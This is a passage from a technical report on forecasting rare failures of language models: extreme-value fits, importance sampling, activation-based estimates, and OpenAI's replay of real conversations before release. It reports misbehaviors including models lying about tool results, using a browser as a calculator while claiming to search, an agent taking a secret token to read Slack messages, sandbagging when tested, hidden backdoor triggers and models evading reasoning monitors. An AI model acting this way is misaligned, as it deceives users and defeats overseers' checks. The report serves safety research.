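and the forecast risk is r = exp(−e^(−Q)). At this step, the paper by Jones and colleagues has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which does not follow from the line before. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the correct sign.

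The forecast is easier to follow through −ln r, which shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top risk is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Then −ln r has fallen from 13.82 to 9.21, or by a third, and the line predicts that it will fall by another third at each further step:

| Prompts | −ln r | Score | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
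| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

A tester whose worst prompt had a one in 10,000 risk of failure would therefore expect the worst among 100,000 prompts to have a risk of about 1.7%. Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5, and the misprinted sign would change the 1.7% to 99.6%. Without the transform, a tester might see that the risk had grown a hundredfold and expect it to keep growing at that rate, which gives 100% at 100,000 prompts and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

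The actual method fits the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score corresponds to a frequency of roughly one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest to one in 100.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out one piece of information, and the researchers removed any prompt that already contained it. They then calculated the probability that the tested model would give one fixed answer, such as a sentence naming the ingredients of chlorine gas. Calculating this probability takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of samples.

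The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all now several generations old. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each test set. In this log-normal baseline, ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail.

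The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. If the 72% and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so a developer relying on one forecast could be badly misled.

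The line underestimated the risk less often than the baseline did, 34% of the time compared with 72%. In forecasts for 10,000 prompts, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude but hardly changed the baseline's.

The researchers forecast two other quantities from the same tail. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

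| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The probability of one fixed answer is only a proxy for the real risk, because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts. They sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The highest risks still lay roughly on a line for many of the substances, though not all. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the risks were much larger, and a forecast has little room to be too high when the true risk is already tens of percent.

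Another experiment varied the system prompt instead of the user's question. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the tested model answered multiple-choice questions about, for example, accepting a temporary shutdown. On average, the forecasts were off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no tested system prompt has made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases the forecasts were only slightly better than the baseline, off by 14 points compared with 18.

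None of these forecasts covered a set of prompts more than 1,000 times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of prompts, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

### A test on unseen paraphrases

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed answers with importance-sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful response. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a query risk of τ or less, and n new prompts arrive independently from the same source, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is

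1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the tested prompts have a query risk above 0.1, a batch of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

The researchers estimated F from a random 30% of the paraphrases in their rewording experiment and used it to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results at a range of thresholds.

This test was fairly easy, though. The 25 paraphrases of each request were divided at random, so practically every request would have appeared in both parts, and the method was not tested on predicting the risk of new kinds of request. The second part was also only a little more than twice the size of the first. If a tester takes F directly from the observed shares, the formula gives zero for any risk above the highest one in the test, so forecasts for much larger deployments still need a fitted tail.

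### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the straight-line method on real user prompts from the WildChat collection that carried a "toxic" label. Their measure of risk was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts had to predict the highest risk among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and its prediction was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. (They chose this example to illustrate a large error.)

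They trace such errors to three sources, one of which is random variation in the highest scores. This variation affects every model in the same way, apart from scale. With the plotting rule that Jones and colleagues appear to have used, it usually makes the forecast too high, which may explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were underestimates.

The second source is curvature. If the scores follow a normal distribution, for instance, their maximum tends toward a Gumbel distribution, but ln S still curves, so the line overestimates the risk. With a heavier tail, the line underestimates it. Extreme value theory describes what happens as the number of prompts grows without limit, so it can't guarantee a straight line over the range of a real forecast.

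The most serious source of error is a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In the three-prompt example from the start of the report, a small sample usually misses the grandmother prompt, and nothing about the other two prompts indicates its much higher risk. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that better forecasting can't solve this. If a model's risks on common prompts carry little information about its risks on rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can predict the risks on the rare ones.

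They propose training the model to be easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The adjustment can only lower a prompt's risk, since otherwise the model could match a high forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply reduced the risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the error by a median factor of 3.3. The model learns from the prompts in the deployment sets, so there is less reason to expect an improvement for kinds of prompt missing from both the test and deployment sets.

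### The case for looking inside the model

Developers often respond to rare failures with adversarial training. A red team of people or programs searches for prompts that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on those prompts. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, argues that this can miss the input that matters most. Users may try prompts that the red team never considered, and attackers may search harder than the team did. A model might also behave well on purpose when it suspects it is in training.

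The essay suggests treating the red team as a process that produces prompts, and estimating the probability that any given prompt it produces is catastrophic. If that probability is one in a billion, a team that tries a million prompts will almost certainly find no catastrophic ones and report that the model passed, and adversarial training will have no such prompts to train on.

Estimating the probability of catastrophe could also help expose a model that hides bad intentions during testing, which the essay calls deceptively aligned. Even a very capable deceptive model would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally. A harmless model would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by accident, so the two probabilities should differ enough that a rough estimate could tell the models apart.

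The essay uses a hypothetical detector to show how to estimate such a probability without finding an example. The detector flags an action only if 20 separate quantities are all unusually large. If a different internal feature of the model drives each quantity, and each feature is active on one input in 100, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. No search would find such an input. This calculation assumes that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1/100.

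The general plan is to describe the distribution of a model's activations at one layer, work out the distribution this produces at the next layer, and repeat until reaching the output. This method would also provide the probabilities needed for Hubinger's penalty on whole classes of inputs. When the essay appeared, the Center's experiments had not yet done better than importance sampling.

### Searching for inputs or modeling activations

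Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on rare target tokens, each of which was a small model's top-ranked output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion prompts (2³²), but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs (2¹⁶).

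Two of the methods search for prompts that produce the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for favoring those prompts. The simpler one calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit on average, then chooses helpful tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it works poorly if the target appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match. The other method starts from a prompt and repeatedly replaces one token, favoring changes that raise the target's logit, so it can find such combinations.

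The other two methods work without finding a successful prompt. Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's final activations on n random prompts and splits each into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It then combines each first part with each second part to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token.

Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one of every 1,000 prompts. If the parts are independent, the true probability is one in a million, and a sample of 65,536 prompts has only a 6% chance of including an example. But about 66 of those prompts will have an unusual first part, and about 66 will have an unusual second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 4,300 of which produce the token,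 so the estimate is one in a million, which is correct. If the two parts tend to be unusual together, the estimate will be too low. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap closes.

Both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the baseline. The baseline was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The simpler search worked better on the smallest models and the token-by-token search on the larger ones.

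Wu and Hilton still see a role for activation methods because search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to work out. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input produces it is about one in 2²⁵⁶. They also argue that training a model to reduce a search-based estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, while reducing an activation-based estimate could remove failures that no search had found.

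### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu wanted to avoid the assumption that the two parts of an activation are independent. Their method applies multilevel splitting, the staged approach already described for partial responses, to activations:

1. Record the model's final activations on random prompts and fit a distribution to them. Theirs is a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values than a bell curve.
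2. Score each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.
3. Set a threshold that only some of the activations pass, note the share that pass, discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the copies at random in a way that favors activations typical under the fitted distribution, and reject any move that falls below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, the point at which the target token becomes the top choice. The product of the noted shares is the estimate.

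Activations vary continuously, so the method can approach a rare event in small steps, whereas changing one token in a prompt may cause a large jump. But the method may reach activations that no real prompt would produce. The fitted distribution can also be wrong in the tail, which led to some severe underestimates on random strings of hexadecimal characters.

The researchers tested the new method on Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often gave estimates of exactly zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

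The true values are uncertain at probabilities this low. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50% of its value.

### When an overestimate is the safer error

To rank these methods, researchers need a rule for how much each error counts. Squared error is useless here, because an estimate of one in 100,000 for an event with a true probability of one in a billion would look almost perfect. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on ρ, the true probability divided by the estimate:

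loss = ρ − ln ρ − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.70, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.40. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a fitted formula before scoring them. That adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how to weigh the two kinds of error. For a true probability t and an estimate e, it is

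loss = ∫ (u − t) × (u + ε)^(−α) du, from u = t to u = e

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The researchers then multiply by t^(α−2), so that a tenfold error costs about the same for a common event as for a rare one. Larger values of α penalize underestimates more heavily. With ε close to zero, the losses for tenfold errors are:

| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
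|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The last row shows the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, the new splitting method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition's errors were mostly overestimates, so it beat the splitting method at α = 2.

Which ranking matters depends on how the estimate will be used. If a developer will release a model only when a catastrophic failure looks rare enough, an overestimate is the safer error, because it leads to a delay or more tests, while an underestimate could lead to a release that should not have happened. If a small team is deciding which of several hundred suspected faults to investigate first, overestimates lead it to investigate the wrong ones, so a balanced loss makes more sense.

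Overestimating is useful only within limits. A method that always gave an estimate of 100% would never underestimate a probability, but it would be useless for making decisions. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimates the rarest events most, so it makes a very safe model look closer to a moderately safe one than it is.

### Estimates without any samples

In May 2026 the Center published a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The method starts with the exact distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes it. It tracks the averages of the activations, how the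 activations vary together and, in versions that need more computation, further numbers that measure departures from a bell curve.

The researchers tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, estimating how often an output unit would pass a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. These probabilities were a hundred times lower than those samples could detect. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly another hundred times lower.

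This is the clearest evidence so far that the Center's approach can beat sampling, but the networks were very unlike language models. Their weights were random, and their inputs came from a bell curve with a known formula. Deeper networks were harder, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The researchers list trained networks and real datasets among the main open problems.

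The longer-term aim is to train models on such estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event that occurs on one in a billion inputs, but an estimate calculated from the weights could account for it from the start. Wu and colleagues successfully trained one tiny network to imitate another this way, though the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### What these forecasts assume about the prompts

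All these methods estimate risk for prompts from a stated distribution, so their estimates apply to real use only if real prompts come from that distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and users may find new purposes for it.

Eshra and colleagues show how much a measured failure rate can depend on the distribution of prompts. They built artificial 40-token prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model and measured how often other models gave extremely long responses. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced at least 20,000 tokens in response to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary. The researchers describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the problem occurs in real use.

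Developers can reduce the mismatch by taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release, or by replaying real conversations. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the forecast after release as new prompts arrive. If the highest query risks start to rise faster than forecast, developers can act before the first serious failure.

Failures caused by a deliberate trigger are harder to forecast. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular sequence of ten tokens. A random prompt would almost never contain it, and the model could behave perfectly on every other prompt, so the highest scores in a test would not reveal the problem. A method based on activations has no advantage if the assumed distribution excludes the trigger, because the true failure rate for that distribution is then zero.

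Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible prompt at least a tiny probability, and then estimating whether the model would ever act catastrophically. This would require a method that is accurate at far lower probabilities than anyone has tested on a trained language model. It would also require a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a harmless model could not meet it by accident.

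## Predicting failure rates before release by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can draw many realistic test prompts from its users' past conversations. OpenAI replays such conversations with a new model before release to estimate how often the model will misbehave, and calls the method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to the GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with how the models behaved in real use.

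### The five steps

1. Pick user messages at random from the current model's recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast.
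5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

If x is a whole conversation up to the user's latest message, the replay estimates

forecast = Σ D_old(x) × r_new(x)

and the failure rate after release is

R = Σ D_new(x) × r_new(x)

The forecast combines the new model's query risks with the old model's input distribution. It is accurate if people talk to the new model much as they talked to the old one and the new model behaves in the replay as it does in the product.

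The old model wrote all the earlier replies in a replayed conversation, so the replay can't show whether the new model would have taken the conversation in another direction earlier on. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

### What the study covered

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

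The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removed identifying information. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all conversations from OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. A failure that occurs mainly when people upload documents would hardly appear in them.

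The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, extremism and help with violence. The other nine include misstating what a tool returned, claiming to be working in the background, and reasoning that the conversation is a test. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on April 20. GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21.

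### Predicting rises and falls

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. OpenAI could already forecast this with Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine of the content categories, so there were 27 changes to predict across three releases.

| Change in the real rate | Replays predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
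|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Replays predicted the large changes much better than the other method, but neither was much better than chance on the small ones. The only large change the replays got wrong was in sexual content, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2. Both methods had predicted a fall.

The extremism category accounts for much of the gap. No model failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism, so that test predicted no change for all three releases, and the researchers counted each prediction as a miss. Without this category, the replays would score 9 of 10 on large changes and the hard prompts would score 7 of 10.

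Hard prompts can also mislead because they reflect how earlier models failed. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

### How close the forecasts were

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measure the error in a forecast rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 are both wrong by a factor of 2. The median error was a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

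These figures look less impressive when compared with a forecast that simply assumes the new model will fail as often as the old one. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for 11 of the 20 categories.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
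| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Over all 20 categories, GPT-5.4's real rates correlate at about 0.88 with the rates from the replays and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, and their order from most to least common changes little from one release to the next.

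The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

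### The test against unchanged rates

The study's main registered hypothesis was that replays would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's old rates would. For a forecast p and K failures in N real replies, the researchers calculated

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

This score is lowest when p equals the observed rate, K/N. The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The researchers tested the difference by trying every combination of sign reversals across the category results. About 66% of these combinations favored the replays at least as strongly as the real data did (p-value = 0.66), so the study does not support the hypothesis.

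Common misbehaviors have the most influence on this average. The replays did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, which almost exactly canceled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when little has changed. The replays predicted the new rates more accurately than the old rates did in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

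OpenAI reasonably considers large changes the most important to predict. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and selecting only the ones that did guarantees that a forecast of no change looks bad.

A tester can partly correct for a fixed bias by also replaying the old model on the same conversations. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was. For sexual content, however, the correction makes the forecast worse, moving it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

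The team also registered the hypothesis that replays would predict failure rates better than the hard prompts. To turn hard-prompt results into rates, it fitted a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models. The replays scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This result doesn't count as confirmation, because the researchers found and corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, p was 0.006.

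They found another mistake at the same stage. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting it raised the p-value for the main hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.66.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

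real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on new prompts) × (replay on new prompts / forecast)

The first ratio measures the error from the simulated environment, since the model and the source of prompts are the same in both rates. The second measures the effect of the change in prompts, since the model and the environment are the same.

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay on new prompts gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3, of which the prompts account for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5. The two errors can also cancel. If the real rate were 10, the forecast would be exactly right, even though the prompts raised the rate by a factor of 1.2 and the environment lowered it by the same factor.

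Imperfect simulation of the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software than ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch they have since fixed. Better engineering might therefore remove many of the largest errors, although this breakdown covers only one release.

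Prompts could change more after another release, for example if the new model comes with a new tool. In the three-prompt bleach example, if the grandmother prompt grew from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic, the failure rate would almost double, from 124 to 244 per 100,000, without any change in the model.

Recent conversations probably make better forecasts than older ones. In the typical category, a single model's failure rate varied more from week to week than from one release to the next. OpenAI updated its system prompts during these periods, so changes in users' prompts may not explain all of this variation.

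### Finding new kinds of failure

The only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic during the study period was calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1. Their audit detected the behavior when they ran it on a simulated GPT-5.1 release, so OpenAI could have known about the problem beforehand. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common failure.

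The researchers also audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, found no new type of misbehavior, and calculated how common a missed type could be. In 700,000 conversations, a behavior that occurs once in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten unknown types at this rate, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The calculation makes the strong assumption that the audit always notices a behavior that appears at least ten times.

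### Whether a replay looks like a test

Real conversations should contain few signs of testing, and Williams and colleagues checked this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete conversation was a test. They also searched the model's private reasoning for metagaming and for statements that it was in an alignment test. They compared replays of GPT-5.2's own conversations with the originals and with six groups of standard tests.

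| Measure | Real use | Replays | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copy seemed to identify standard tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

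Replays are clearly far closer to real use than standard tests are. But the similar percentages don't rule out that a model can tell a replay from a real conversation, because the copy judged each conversation separately and only on whether it looked like a test. For coding agents, the researchers ran a stricter check by showing a judge a real ending and a simulated ending side by side.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

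A coding agent's session is harder to replay than a chat, which requires little more than its text. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, and a tester can rarely restore all of these to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to make up the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, and replayed the final turn of each with GPT-5.5. The simulator could draw on four kinds of information:

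- the original session, so that an identical command could return an identical result, including a temporary fault
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated final turns, presented in random order, and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. However, the judge may miss clues that the model under test would detect.

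The team also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The simulated misbehavior rates were close to the real ones, although OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the error bars. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the simulated categories.

### Replays with public conversations

Outside testers can't see OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test straight-line forecasts. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and users who received free access and agreed to publication. The researchers replayed the last turn of 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

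The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect misalignment. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

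An outside tester could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. The researchers didn't test it on agents.

### Failures that replays miss

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even some of the published forecasts probably depend on very few cases. If the GPT-5.4 replay used about 200,000 conversations, its forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism came from two or three flagged replies.

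A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the selection, as in importance sampling. This wouldn't help with failures that depend on an ability or tool that no past conversation used.

Comparing forecasts with real use also does little to reveal grading mistakes. Both rates come from the same graders, so they could match closely even if the graders wrongly flagged so many acceptable outputs that both rates were far too high. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but acknowledge that the graders may still be imperfect.

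### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often the new model would produce disallowed content. For GPT-5.6, it published separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for use by its own staff.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's Codex tasks with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor classified each result by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When one user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

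| Flags | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because the counts are small, the 53% drop in level 3 flags has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%. But the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. OpenAI treats the results mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside users have different tasks.

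The evidence on whether the replays looked like tests was less reassuring than in the ChatGPT study. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. Because several models produced the original sessions, OpenAI considers a side-by-side comparison more informative. A judge shown a simulated turn and a real one picked the simulated turn as real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also reports almost identical rates of metagaming in simulated and real use.

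The monitor read the model's reasoning to decide whether an action was misaligned, so the flags also depend on that reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehavior that was harder to detect. This problem may be growing. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

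## Reducing unacceptable outputs by training, selection and filtering

If a model's forecast failure rate is too high, its developer can train the model further, sample several responses and choose among them, or block responses that look unacceptable. Training changes the model's output distribution, while selection and filtering change only which outputs reach the user.

### What reward training does in theory

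In reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the text fluent and varied. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, q(y) the trained model's, and β the strength of the penalty. The training tries to maximize

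average reward under q − β × KL(q, p), where KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best possible q, define a new distribution

t(y) = p(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives reward(y) = β × (ln t(y) − ln p(y) + ln Z). When this replaces the reward in the objective, the terms in p cancel and leave

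β × ln Z − β × KL(q, t)

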